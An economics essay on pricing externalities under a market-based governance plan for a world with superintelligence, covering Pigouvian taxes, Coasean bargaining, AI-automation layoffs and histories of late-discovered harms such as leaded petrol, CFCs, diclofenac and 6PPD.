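# Pricing externalities in a market-based governance regime, and finding the ones no price reflects

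## What an externality is and what a market-based regime must do about it

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and that the decision-maker does not pay or receive. The standard example is factory smoke, which makes the neighbours spend more on washing clothes. That spending appears neither in the factory's accounts nor in the price of its goods. Economists have spent about a century working out how to charge for such effects, mostly with pollution in mind. In January 2026, charging for them became one half of a plan for governing a society that has superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain.

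The plan, only a few sentences long, came in a comment by the philosopher Simon Goldstein on Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay on what society should aim for once such AI exists. *Viatopia* warned that without a positive vision, people would get whatever markets and geopolitics happened to produce, with little reason to expect it to be good. Goldstein replied that markets might be the best route available. He proposed preventing any single superintelligence from dominating the market, having governments put Pigouvian taxes (taxes equal to the harm done) on externalities, and letting a good future emerge from trade. He wrote that designing competition and tax rules that hold up against superintelligence would be "No easy task, but at least it is well-defined." But the tax part is well-defined only if someone has a list of the externalities.

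Another commenter in the thread pointed out that the fundamental theorems of welfare economics establish only that markets without failures are Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Goldstein had cited the theorems as grounds for thinking that such markets maximise social welfare. But a world that is wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion can be Pareto efficient, and so can a world in which billions stay as poor as they are today. Goldstein agreed that transfers of wealth had to be part of the picture, said that the phrase "tax measures" had been meant to cover them, and conceded that the comment had underplayed them. The amended hypothesis was that markets, remedies for market failure and redistribution might together be enough, without a brand new set of institutions. Goldstein and Salib (2026) have since made that case at length in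 *Liberalism Forever*.

Kenneth Arrow, in *The Organization of Economic Activity* (1969), credited the commenter's point to Vilfredo Pareto: a market's efficiency is no reason to accept its outcome unless people already accept how it distributes income. In the ideal case, the remedy is a lump-sum transfer, a payment that does not depend on anything the recipient does. Real governments mostly tax income and spending, which people can change in response, so redistribution has costs that the theorems leave out. This is a serious problem for the plan, but it is separate from externalities, because a society that had settled who should own what would still have to deal with the smoke.

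### Why the theorem needs every effect to have a price

Under the first welfare theorem, as Arrow presented it, a market outcome is Pareto efficient if two main conditions hold. The first is that everyone faces the same prices and takes them as given. The second is that everything that affects a person's well-being is something that person buys at those prices.

To prove this, suppose a rearrangement would make a few people better off and nobody worse off. What the winners would receive must cost more than they can afford, because otherwise they would have bought it already. What everyone else would receive must cost at least as much as what they have now. The total cost of the rearrangement is therefore more than the value of everything the economy owns and produces. Firms already choose the most valuable output they can, so no change in production can cover the gap, and the rearrangement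 is impossible.

The step about the winners fails when there is an externality. The factory's neighbour would give up some income for cleaner air, and may well be able to afford it, but has nowhere to buy it. Some improvements can therefore remain unmade in a market.

Arrow also showed that the theorem holds again if each person's consumption of each good, as it affects each other person, counts as a separate commodity with its own price. An economy of n people and m goods would then have n²m commodities, so a town of 1,000 people with 100 goods would need 100 million prices. In this tradition an externality is a type of missing market, as Nathalie Berta puts it in a history of the concept.

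Those markets are missing for several reasons. Nobody can supply clean air to one house and withhold it from the house next door, so nobody can charge for it. Many of the imagined commodities would also have only one buyer and one seller, which leaves no competition to set a price. Arrow added a more general cause of market failure, which is that people lack the information they need to make a deal, as when an insurer cannot tell long-lived customers from short-lived ones. This lack of information is most extreme when nobody has noticed the harm.

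### Four ways to make the decision-maker pay

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou described cases where one person, while serving a second for pay, incidentally helps or harms others, with no practical way to collect payment from those who benefit or compensate those who suffer. His examples of harm include chimney smoke and a landowner whose game-keeping lets rabbits overrun the farm next door. His examples of benefit include private lamps that light the street and, most important, scientific research. The state could correct both kinds with "bounties and taxes". In modern terms, marginal damage is the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others, and a Pigouvian tax charges that amount per unit so that the decision-maker faces the full cost. The name came into use late. *A History of Pricing Pollution* (Banzhaf 2020) found that the economists who drew up the first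 detailed pollution charges in the 1960s hardly cited Pigou and called their proposals "effluent charges".

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that Pigou's followers had treated a two-sided problem as one-sided. Stopping a rancher's cattle from straying saves the neighbouring farmer's crops but leaves the rancher with fewer cattle. Suppose the third steer in a herd destroys $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, keeping the steer adds $3 to the rancher's costs. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and the rancher gives up that money by keeping it. Either way, the rancher keeps the steer only if it earns more than $3 beyond its other costs, so the law determines who pays whom but doesn't affect the size of the herd.

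Private deals of this kind are called Coasean bargaining. The result depends on bargaining being free, an assumption Coase called "very unrealistic". Transaction costs are the costs of finding the affected parties, agreeing terms and enforcing them, and Coase's list of them begins with the need "to discover who it is that one wishes to deal with". Two neighbours can manage this, but the residents of a smoky city cannot, and Coase thought government regulation was most likely to help in such cases. Regulation also costs money, though, and Coase expected that the cost would often exceed the gain, in which case the sensible policy is to leave the harm alone.

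Liability is a legal duty to compensate people for harm done, and it is much older than the economics of externalities. Coase quotes a judge who in 1752 refused to treat a blocked view as a nuisance, because if it were one, "there could be no great towns". A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has the same reason to limit that harm as a firm that pays a tax on it. Under liability, though, the firm pays only after the harm is done, and only if a victim can show who did what.

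A permit market caps total emissions and lets firms trade the rights to emit. *Pollution, Property and Prices* (Dales, 1968) proposed one for water pollution, in which a control board would issue a fixed number of rights, each good for one ton of waste, and scarcity would give them a price. Thomas Crocker had outlined a more elaborate version for air pollution two years earlier. Permits set the quantity of pollution and let the price adjust, while a tax does the reverse. Which works better when the regulator is unsure of firms' costs is a separate question.

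### An example with every number known

Suppose the q-th unit of some product is worth 100 − q dollars to its buyer, costs 20 dollars to make, and does 30 dollars of harm to people who neither make nor buy it.

With no policy, production continues until the last unit is worth what it costs to make. That means 100 − q = 20, so output is 80. The last unit is worth 20 to its buyer but costs society 50, including the harm.

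A tax of 30 raises the producer's cost to 50 per unit, so output falls to 50, where 100 − q = 50. The units no longer produced, from the 50th to the 80th, were all worth less than the 50 they cost society. The shortfall rises steadily from 0 at the 50th unit to 30 at the 80th, so the total loss avoided is the area of a triangle, ½ × 30 × 30 = 450.

| | No tax | Tax of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 80 | 50 |
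| Gain to buyers and producers, before tax | 3,200 | 2,750 |
| Harm to others | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| Net gain to society | 800 | 1,250 |

The remaining harm of 1,500 comes from goods worth more than the harm they do, so a regulator who banned them would make society poorer.

A cap of 50 tradable permits gives the same result. The holder of the last permit can make a unit that costs 20 and sells for 50, so permits trade at 30, the same amount as the tax. Free bargaining also leads to 50 units. The victims would pay up to 30 to prevent any given unit, and the buyer and producer together gain less than 30 from each unit beyond the 50th, so they accept payment to forgo it. Full liability also leads to 50 units, since the producer must pay 30 in damages for each one.

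These approaches differ in where the money goes. The tax raises 1,500 for the treasury, which doesn't have to pass it on to the people breathing the smoke. Under liability, those people receive the 1,500. Under permits, it goes to the treasury if the government auctions them and stays with the firms if the government hands them out free. Under bargaining with no liability, the victims pay. Pricing a harm perfectly therefore doesn't settle the commenter's question about distribution.

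### Harms that the regulator has not noticed

The example took the figure of 30 as given. Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I* argues that the theory of Pigouvian taxes makes the same kind of assumption in general, since it supposes that regulators can know the right tax when they have no way of knowing it. It quotes William Baumol, who accepted the approach in principle but admitted in 1972 that "we do not know how to estimate the magnitudes of the social costs".

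The objection is fair, but even a rough estimate of the damage can recover much of the loss. In the example, a tax of t leads to output of 80 − t, and the loss compared with the best outcome is ½(30 − t)². A regulator who guesses 15, half the true damage, cuts output to 65 and the loss to 112.5, which recovers three-quarters of the 450 lost without a tax. Overshooting loses as much as undershooting by the same amount, so a tax of 60 cuts output to 20 and is no better than no tax. The exact fraction depends on the example's straight lines and constant damage, and a rough guess would be much less reliable if the harm jumped at some threshold. Still, a regulator who knows about the harm but badly misjudges its size can capture most of the benefit, while one who does not know about it sets no tax, so output stays at 80 and society loses the whole 450.

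Some economists of the late 1960s responded to Baumol's difficulty by giving up on the perfect tax. *Efficiency without Optimality* describes an approach in which public authorities first pick a pollution standard and then use either a uniform tax or tradable permits to meet it at low cost. Dales shared this view and thought ignorance was endemic to policy making. A regulator who sets a standard doesn't need to know that the damage is 30, but someone must still know which substance needs a standard.

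We can sort harms by what people know about them. Some are known and priced. Pigou's example was the British petrol duty and motor-car licence, which charged drivers for wearing out the roads, though in a "very incomplete and partial manner". The open question for such harms is whether the price is about right.

Other harms are known but unpriced. Pigou could itemise the damage from factory smoke but still had to call it an "uncharged loss". Such harms may go unpriced because of politics, because they are hard to measure, or because, as Coase pointed out, charging for them would cost more than it saved. Because these harms are known, people can at least argue about why they have no price.

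Undiscovered externalities are harms that no price, tax, permit or liability rule reflects and that nobody able to act on them has yet identified. A person downstream may know that the water has gone bad, but the harm stays in this group until someone able to act on it connects the water to a cause. None of the four instruments corrects the harm, because the regulator does not tax or cap it, the victims do not know whom to bargain with, and nobody sues. Liability has one advantage, in that a court can still order compensation if the harm is discovered years later, but by then the damage has happened. The market for the product itself shows no sign of the problem, since buyers are content, firms cover their costs, and supply equals demand at 80.

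One activity can belong to all three groups at once. Pigou's list of smoke's effects covers damage to buildings and vegetables, the costs of laundry, cleaning rooms and extra artificial light, and harm "in many other ways", but it doesn't name illness. A tax based only on the named items would have charged factories for laundry and lighting but not for illness, and anyone reading the tax code would have concluded that smoke was priced. Economists did no better at noticing such harms. Allen Kneese, the leading specialist in pollution charges, wrote in 1971 that pollution in its modern forms "seems to have crept up on governments" and on several scientific disciplines, including economics.

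So Goldstein's tax rule is well-defined, and the set of harms to apply it to is not. A regime that means to rely on prices has to do a good deal besides setting rates:

- It has to decide which effects on other people count, since people object to plenty of things that a free society lets their neighbours do.
- It has to look for harms that no price reflects.
- It has to pay for the looking. The firm that causes a harm gains nothing by finding it, and each victim may lose too little to investigate.
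- It has to put a figure on each harm it finds, the 30 that the example supplied for nothing.
- It has to choose between tax, permits, bargaining and liability, and then measure, collect and enforce.
- It has to watch for displacement, a shift of harm from a priced form to an unpriced one in response to the price.
- It has to arrange some cover against the harms still missing from the list, because the tax on those is zero.

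## Deciding which effects count as externalities

Almost everything a person does affects somebody else. A new bakery takes customers from the old one, a bidder at an auction raises the price for the other bidders, and a passenger who plays music on a bus annoys everyone within earshot. None of them has to pay for these effects. A government that tried to charge for all of them would need something like Arrow's 100 million prices for a town of 1,000 people, and few people would want to live under such a system. So before anyone measures a harm, somebody has to decide whether it should count as an externality. Economics can settle some of these cases, but the rest have to be settled through law and politics.

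### Effects that work only through prices

A new bakery's effect on its rivals is a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works only through market prices. Economists traditionally don't count these among the externalities to be priced. Suppose a town buys 1,000 loaves a day at $4, and the new bakery brings the price down to $3.90. On those 1,000 loaves, sellers lose $100 a day and buyers save $100. A tax that charged the new bakery for its rivals' loss would ignore the buyers' equal gain and protect the old bakeries from competition at their customers' expense.

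People also change what they do when prices move, for instance by eating a little more bread. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, explain why these changes normally don't matter either. Someone who has already made the best choice at the old price is almost no worse off with slightly more or slightly less. The argument holds only if people and firms take prices as given, those prices reflect social costs, and the winners and losers belong to the same economy.

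Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that it is unsafe to exclude effects that work through prices. They asked whether a government could introduce a small tax, compensate every household so that nobody was worse off, and still have money left over. If it could, the market had missed a possible gain. Starting from an economy with no taxes, the money left over per unit of tax is Π − B, where Π is the change in firms' profits and B is the change in what households must spend to stay as well off as before. Both leave out the direct effects of price changes, which cancel out. They still include the effects of pollution, as well as those of changes in the average quality of goods on sale, the time people spend searching, and the care they take when nobody can observe them. Markets determine these things too, and a change in prices can alter them.

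Used cars are a simple case. Suppose ten owners have cars worth $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000 to them, and buyers cannot tell the cars apart. At a price of $4,000, only the four worst cars are for sale, and their owners value them at $2,500 on average. At $6,000, six cars are for sale and the average is $3,500. The extra $2,000 in price is a transfer from buyers to sellers and cancels out, but the improvement in quality does not. For markets like this, Greenwald and Stiglitz found that any small tax that raises average quality is beneficial. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, had already made the point for economies where people cannot insure against every event.

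In *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics*, Stiglitz (1991) describes the result as a theorem about market economies with imperfect information and incomplete markets. Such economies are inefficient even when those defects are taken as given, because a government could use taxes or subsidies to make everyone better off. Greenwald and Stiglitz thought this description fitted "for practical purposes, all economies". That is awkward for Goldstein's plan, which relies on the welfare theorems, and for anyone compiling a list of externalities, since any price change might belong on it.

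But the theorem proves that some helpful tax exists without identifying it, and Greenwald and Stiglitz set aside the politics of enacting it. If a regulator treated every price effect as a possible externality, firms could complain whenever they lost a customer. It seems more workable to keep excluding price effects by default. Anyone challenging that default should have to identify something other than the price that changed, such as the quality of used cars, and show in which direction it moved.

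### Harms that are not worth correcting

In their 1962 article *Externality*, James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine argued that an external effect matters for policy only if a change in the activity could make the victim better off without making the person responsible worse off. The $1,500 of harm that remained under the tax in the earlier example is real, but it fails this test. The 49th unit is worth $31 to its buyer and producer together, and the victims would pay at most $30 to prevent it, so the two sides could not agree on a deal.

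Paniagua, a political economist at King's College London, also considers what it would cost to organise a correction when deciding whether an effect counts as an externality. A smelly passenger on the subway bothers everyone in the carriage, but a special police force to remove such passengers would cost far more than the fresh air is worth.

This reasoning can go wrong if a regulator applies it one case at a time instead of comparing the total harm with the cost of a rule that covers all of it. Suppose 40 bus passengers would each pay 5 cents for quiet, and the one playing music would stop for 50 cents. Stopping the music would produce a net gain of $1.50, which isn't worth paying an inspector $20 to secure. But if the same thing happens on a million bus rides a year, the possible gain is $1.5 million, and a rule with signs and occasional fines may cost much less.

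The cost of correcting an externality can also change. Condon points out in *Is Climate Change an Externality?* that before the car industry invented the catalytic converter, reducing exhaust pollution looked expensive enough to bankrupt it. The industry invented the device, Condon says, only because the law threatened to shut it down. A regulator that had decided not to count exhaust fumes as an externality because they were too expensive to fix would have been wrong about the expense, and would have removed the legal threat that led to the invention.

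Some effects need no new price because people already deal with them. Steven Cheung found in 1973, as Paniagua recounts, that beekeepers and apple growers had been making contracts for decades. James Meade had used them in 1952 as a case for subsidies, because the bees pollinate the orchards and the growers seemed not to pay for it. *Social Externalities and Economic Analysis* (Fleurbaey, Kanbur and Viney, 2020) lists ways of dealing with effects other than payment, including altruism, moral norms, mutual monitoring and joint decision-making. For example, parents greatly affect their children, and love and duty give parents much of the incentive to act well that a tax would otherwise have to provide, though not always enough.

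### Who holds the right

Coase's two-sided view makes it harder to say who causes a harm, since a factory's smoke hurts people only if they live near it. Whether the externality is the neighbours' dirty air or the factory's lost output depends on who initially had the right to decide whether the factory could emit smoke.

Suppose a café makes an extra $100 a month by playing music outdoors, its neighbour wants quiet, and bargaining is free. If quiet is worth $70 a month to the neighbour, the music plays no matter who holds the right, as with Coase's rancher and farmer. The right only determines whether the café has to pay the neighbour. But suppose the neighbour is a pensioner who could pay at most $60 a month for quiet but would not give it up for less than $150.

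| | Café has the right to play | Neighbour has the right to quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour would pay $70 for quiet, or accept $70 to give it up | Music; nobody pays | Music; café pays $70 to $100 |
| Neighbour would pay at most $60, or accept no less than $150 | Music; nobody pays | Quiet; nobody pays |

In the second row, the outcome depends on who holds the right at the start, even though bargaining costs nothing. Part of the gap between $60 and $150 comes from wealth, because income limits what the pensioner can offer but not what they can refuse. People also tend to ask more for something they already have than they would pay to get it. Coase's rancher and farmer avoided the problem because both were running businesses, and $3 of crops is worth $3 to a farmer whether he is paying to protect them or being paid for their loss. Health and quiet have no such fixed value, so Coase's conclusion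 is much less secure for them.

Both outcomes in the second row are Pareto efficient, so efficiency cannot determine which one to choose. Who holds the right also affects the tax. If a regulator asks what the pensioner would pay for quiet, the charge will be $60, and the café will pay it and keep playing music. If the regulator asks what the pensioner would accept to put up with the music, the charge will be $150, and the music will stop. By choosing the question, the regulator assigns the right, perhaps without anyone noticing. Getting people to give honest figures is a separate problem that comes after this one.

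### Whose losses count

The usual definition of an externality refers to costs that fall on people, without specifying which people. Fleurbaey and colleagues quote some of Pigou's less familiar examples, which show that even he was inconsistent about whose costs to count. In one, English financiers make a war possible by lending to a foreign government. Pigou wanted to subtract the loss that "Englishmen in general" suffer when the war impoverishes the world from the interest the financiers earn, but his calculation leaves out the losses of the people in the war. In another, women work in factories shortly before and after giving birth. There Pigou counted the damage to their children's health, even though the children could not bargain with anyone and some had not been born.

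Choosing whose gains and losses to count can matter more than any improvement in measurement. Suppose a tonne of some pollutant does $10 of damage at home, $40 abroad and $50 to people not yet born. The tax equal to marginal damage is $10 if only people at home count, $50 if people abroad count too, and $100 if people not yet born are also included. The boundary also affects whether pecuniary effects cancel out. If the bakers who lose $100 a day live across a border, the home country's account shows only the $100 gain, and the neighbouring country's shows only the loss.

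Foreigners can complain through their governments, but future people cannot buy, sue or vote. They would benefit from lower emissions today but have no direct way to pay for them, so the idea of a mutual gain fits them badly. Someone alive now has to act for them. The definition leaves out animals entirely. In Pigou's example of rabbits overrunning a farm, the rabbits count only as damage to the farmer's crops. An animal's suffering counts only to the extent that some person minds it. A society that thinks animals matter in themselves has to add them by law. The welfare theorems don't help decide who should count, because they start with a given list of people.

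### AI layoffs as a test case

A dispute over AI layoffs shows how much depends on these choices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that when a firm replaces workers with AI, it destroys some of the demand other firms depend on. They call this a demand externality and conclude that only a Pigouvian tax on automation fully corrects it.

In one of the paper's illustrations of its model, scaled here to a wage of $100 per task, seven identical firms sell the same good.

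1. A task costs $100 with a worker and $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. Each further task is harder to hand over: when a share α of tasks is automated, integrating the next one costs an extra $100 × α.
2. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay, which leaves $70 missing. Workers spend half their income on this industry's goods, so the industry loses $35 of sales. Owners spend nothing on those goods.
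3. The firms share the industry's revenue equally. The firm that automated the task therefore bears $5 of the loss, and its six rivals bear the other $30.
4. Each firm keeps automating until the integration cost reaches 70 − 5 = $65, which happens at 65% of tasks. If the firms decided jointly they would count the full $35 and stop at 35%.

In general, the tax is ℓ(1 − 1/N), where ℓ is the demand lost per automated task and N is the number of firms. This is the part of the loss that falls on rivals. Here the tax is $30, and it lowers automation to 35%. More competition makes the gap larger, while a monopolist would bear the whole loss and need no tax. Agreements to hold back fail because each firm profits from automating regardless of what the others do. A universal basic income doesn't change the result either, because it raises every firm's sales by the same amount however much they automate.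 In the model, both wage income and profits are lower at 65% automation than at 35%, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the difference as waste that hurts both workers and owners.

The obvious objection is that this is a pecuniary effect. Each firm in the basic model makes the same quantity of goods however much it automates, so its rivals lose revenue only because the price falls. Going from 35% to 65% automation lowers the price by $10.50 per unit and the average cost of production by $6, so owners lose $4.50 per unit. Buyers get as many goods as before for $10.50 less per unit, but that gain is missing from the accounts, which measure workers' welfare by money wages and owners' by money profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas come close to conceding this when they discuss more productive AI, saying that their measure understates the real gains in consumption. A regulator should also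 be suspicious of the 35% that they call the cooperative optimum, because a cartel of the seven firms would choose the same level.

The assumption about owners matters too. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to a different forecast of an AI-driven collapse in demand, makes the accounting point that every dollar of output is someone's income. Income that moves from workers to owners is spent or saved, and savings finance investment. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax their assumption in an extension, and with the values above, the effect disappears once owners spend half of their profits on the industry's goods. They reply that owners probably spend less than that. But money spent elsewhere creates demand in other industries, so a loss of sales in one industry is weak evidence of a loss overall. Total spending could still fall if owners saved heavily and interest rates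 could not drop far enough to turn the savings into investment. Factories would then stand idle and the loss would be real, but the basic model does not include this because it holds output fixed.

So the effect on rivals' sales probably should not go on the list, but the gap between a displaced worker's old wage and the value of their next job might. Suppose the 30% of pay that the worker recovers is the full value of whatever they do next. Automating the task then uses $30 of AI to free labour worth $30 elsewhere, so society gains nothing even before the cost of integration. The firm still saves $70. Price effects no longer cancel out because the wage no longer reflects what the labour costs society. On these numbers the gap to correct is $70, more than twice the tax that the demand argument produces. If displaced workers soon find work that is just as valuable, the gap is zero.

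Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, whose work Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention, find too much automation when displaced workers cannot borrow to get through the transition. That is a missing market of the kind Greenwald and Stiglitz had in mind, and it would justify action even if there were only one firm. The case for counting layoffs as externalities therefore depends on how long people stay out of work and whether they can borrow or insure against it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement is not yet large enough for the effect they describe to be visible, and a later version of their abstract presents the model as one of "a transitioning economy".

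### Whether the concept hides political choices

In August 2026, the newsletter Unpopular Front interpreted the same paper as Marx's account of coercive competition put into economists' language. Some critics think the translation loses something important. Condon discusses *Free Gifts*, in which the political theorist Alyssa Battistoni argues that social costs are better understood as a "struggle between classes with disparate power" than as a trade between equals. The example of the pensioner and the café shows why. If the café starts with the right to play music, the pensioner's poverty is enough to make the music efficient, and a reader could not tell from the word "externality" that anything political has happened.

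Condon goes further and questions the aim of finding an optimal amount of pollution. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the US Environmental Protection Agency to limit pollution to the level "requisite to protect the public health", regardless of whether the last tonne benefited industry more than it harmed its victims. Condon also notes that courts treated pollution as a wrong long before Pigou, under nuisance law, whose name expresses a judgement about what people owe each other. On this view, one can treat climate change as a moral harm and address it through nuisance suits or even criminal law.

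Fleurbaey and colleagues would keep the concept while accepting much of this. They would call any influence on a third party an externality if no economic, social or psychological mechanism aligns private and social interests. Calling something an externality in this sense does not commit anyone to pricing it, and they think prices are plainly wrong for some of the relationships the definition covers. However, the definition makes the list of externalities very long, and they admit that it is hard to say which mechanism suits which case.

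The critics are right that no calculation can settle who holds the starting right or whose losses count. A regulator who presents a tax rate as pure arithmetic hides both choices. But dropping the concept of externalities would not avoid them. Legislators writing a law to protect public health still have to decide whose health to protect, and how much protection is enough when some people are far more sensitive than others. The practical remedy is to make these choices in public, before the calculation.

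### A checklist for admitting an effect

The political questions come first here, because the answers to the economic ones depend on them.

1. **Whose losses are in the sum?** The legislature should say whether foreigners, future people and animals count, and who speaks for those who cannot speak for themselves.
2. **Who holds the right at the start?** Write it down before asking anyone what the harm is worth.
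3. **What changes apart from prices?** If the answer is nothing, leave the effect off. If someone can name a change in quality, safety or idle labour, examine that change directly.
4. **Does anything already deal with it?** Look for contracts, norms and existing laws, as Cheung did with the bees.
5. **Would a rule covering every case gain more than it costs?** If not, record the estimate and a date to look again, so that a harm set aside because it was expensive to correct does not stay off the list after it becomes cheap.

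## Finding harms that no price reflects

A regulator can apply that checklist only to effects that somebody has already noticed. Regulators can't learn from economic theory where to look for others, so the best guide is how people found earlier harms. The four products below all worked and sold well, and their makers had no commercial reason to suspect them of causing harm. The first rule on each product came between 12 and about 60 years after wide use began.

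### Leaded petrol

Lead first went into petrol in 1922 as tetraethyl lead, a compound that stops engines from knocking. The first sign of danger came within a few years, when workers handling the compound at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, fell ill. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, 80% of those affected had convulsions and five died.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was more worried about the general public. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) quotes an April 1925 speech in which he predicted that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. A month later, he told a federal hearing that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would not recognise a mild case of poisoning from inhaled lead. Sales resumed after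 a brief pause, and by 1950 almost all petrol contained lead.

Before the 1940s no instrument could measure lead in the small quantities that mattered. Then physicists perfected the mass spectrometer for the atomic bomb project, and the geochemist Clair Patterson used it to show how much lead had built up in the environment and in people. In 1979 Herbert Needleman measured the lead in children's milk teeth and found that those with more lead learned less well in class.

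By then lead was already on its way out of American petrol, mainly because it ruins catalytic converters, which could fix the crisis of carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in cities. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made retailers sell unleaded petrol from 1974, as *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* recounts, and new cars needed converters from 1975. The EPA was also working on a health-based rule, but it chose not to rely on a 1972 National Research Council report because several contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries. The lead industry cited the same report as evidence that there was no health concern, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*.

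Employees of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive in petrol, argued in 1974 that the lead in soil around houses came from paint. Surveys in Minnesota later found that children had more lead in their blood where there was more lead in the soil, and that traffic and city size helped predict soil lead levels. The state had no legal power to ban leaded petrol, so it petitioned Congress, and the EPA began a rapid phasedown in January 1986. Children's blood lead fell sharply after the 1975 and 1986 changes, which is some of the best evidence that petrol had been a major source.

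### CFCs and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, who had also developed leaded petrol, discovered the first chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. Because they hardly react with anything, they became the standard coolant in refrigerators and a common propellant in spray cans. According to EBSCO, the scientist James Lovelock worked out in 1970 that most of the CFCs ever released were still in the air.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked what would eventually happen to CFCs. In June 1974 they warned that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, the layer that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any loss. Even so, American consumers boycotted CFC sprays in 1975, and the government then banned most of them. *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021) dates the ban to 1976, while the University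 of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* gives 1978. Russell Peterson, a former DuPont chemist who chaired the president's Council on Environmental Quality, argued for the ban on the ground that "Chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty."

Models had predicted that total ozone would fall by about 1% a decade worldwide, too little to detect for years. In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a far larger drop every spring in an unexpected place, over their station at Halley Bay.

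*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), an account from inside NASA, reports that the agency's software flagged early satellite readings of this "ozone hole", contrary to the popular story that it threw them away. The software was built for readings between 200 and 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of ozone overhead, and flagged anything far outside that range. When the team processed the October 1983 data in June 1984, it noticed the flags within hours. It then compared the satellite readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had recorded about 300 units, roughly twice as much. The ground station was wrong, probably because of an operator's error, but the disagreement delayed the team until the next season's data arrived.

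The British readings could have settled the matter, but the Survey had not sent them to the international archive that NASA used. One of Farman's co-authors had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values. The letter went to a centre that didn't run the satellite instruments, and nobody had processed their data yet.

In September 1987, 26 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, although an Antarctic expedition the year before had concluded only that such chemicals "probably" played an important part in ozone loss. By late 1988 the cause was clear. Farman later credited the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement" in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*.

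### Diclofenac and India's vultures

Diclofenac is a common human painkiller, on sale since 1973. Farmers in India began giving it to cattle when cheap generic versions appeared in the early 1990s, and its veterinary use was widespread from 1994. In 1996 Vibhu Prakash of the Bombay Natural History Society found only half as many nesting pairs of vultures in a national park near Delhi as observers had counted in 1984. Colleagues had seen similar declines, but each had thought the problem was limited to their own site. Vulture numbers fell by more than 95% within a few years.

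People suspected that a new disease, pesticides or even deliberate poisoning by Western countries was killing the vultures. In 2004, researchers found that the vultures were dying of kidney failure after eating the carcasses of cattle treated with the drug, even when only traces of it remained. India banned the drug's veterinary use in 2006, but farmers still get around the ban by using doses meant for people, and the vultures have not recovered.

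It took another 18 years to estimate the full harm to people. Vultures can strip a cow carcass in 40 minutes. Without them, carcasses rot in the open or end up in rivers, and feed dogs and rats that spread disease. *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) estimates how many people died as a result.

Nobody had counted vultures by district before the collapse, so the study used maps of where the affected species could live. It compared the change in death rates after 1994 in districts well suited to vultures with the change in districts that had few vultures to begin with. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any permanent gap between the two groups and of any change that affects both equally. It assumes that death rates in the two groups would have changed in parallel without the collapse, as they did from 1988 to 1993.

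By 2000–2005 the vulture districts had 1.26 more deaths per 1,000 people each year than the comparison predicted. When Frank and Sudarshan also allowed each state to have its own trend, the estimate fell to 0.48 more deaths per 1,000, a 4.7% increase in the death rate. They prefer this estimate, which implies about 104,000 extra deaths a year. At $665,000 per life, the damage comes to $69.4 billion a year.

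The main sample covers 153 districts with complete records. In a larger sample of up to 324, the estimates that allow for state trends are 0.26 or lower and too imprecise to rule out zero. In urban areas, where carcass dumps are close to crowds, the effect stays large in both samples. In the main analysis, deaths also rose more where there was more livestock, as expected if the loss of vultures caused them. The loss of vultures seems likely to have killed a great many people, but the figure of 104,000 is much less certain.

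### A tyre chemical and coho salmon

Tyre makers introduced 6PPD in the 1960s to stop ozone in the air from cracking rubber. The Scientist's *Tire Rubber Preservative Harms Coho Salmon, Study Suggests* reports that people in the Pacific Northwest began to say in the 1980s that coho salmon were dying in city streams. From the 1990s, biologists systematically recorded these deaths in creeks where people had improved the habitat for fish. In the worst streams, more than 90% of returning adults can die before spawning in a given year.

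The deaths followed rain, so researchers suspected runoff from roads, which carries a complex mix of chemicals. They connected the deaths to traffic and then to tyre rubber. Eventually they had the toxic substance's chemical formula but couldn't identify it. According to King County's *Salmon deaths in urban streams linked to tires*, the breakthrough came when Zhenyu Tian realised that the substance might be related to a tyre ingredient rather than being an ingredient itself. It was 6PPD-quinone, which forms when 6PPD reacts with ozone, as it is meant to.

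*A ubiquitous tire rubber-derived chemical induces acute mortality in coho salmon* (Tian, 2021), first published in December 2020, reported that the chemical kills half the fish at 800 nanograms per litre. Later tests on young coho found the same effect at 41 to 95 nanograms per litre, which makes the chemical roughly 8 to 20 times as toxic as first estimated.

In October 2023 California listed tyres containing 6PPD as a "priority product". Under the *Final Regulatory Text* (2023) from the state's Department of Toxic Substances Control (DTSC), makers had 180 days to submit a first analysis of alternatives, but the listing is not a ban. As of May 2026 neither the United States nor the European Union had banned the chemical.

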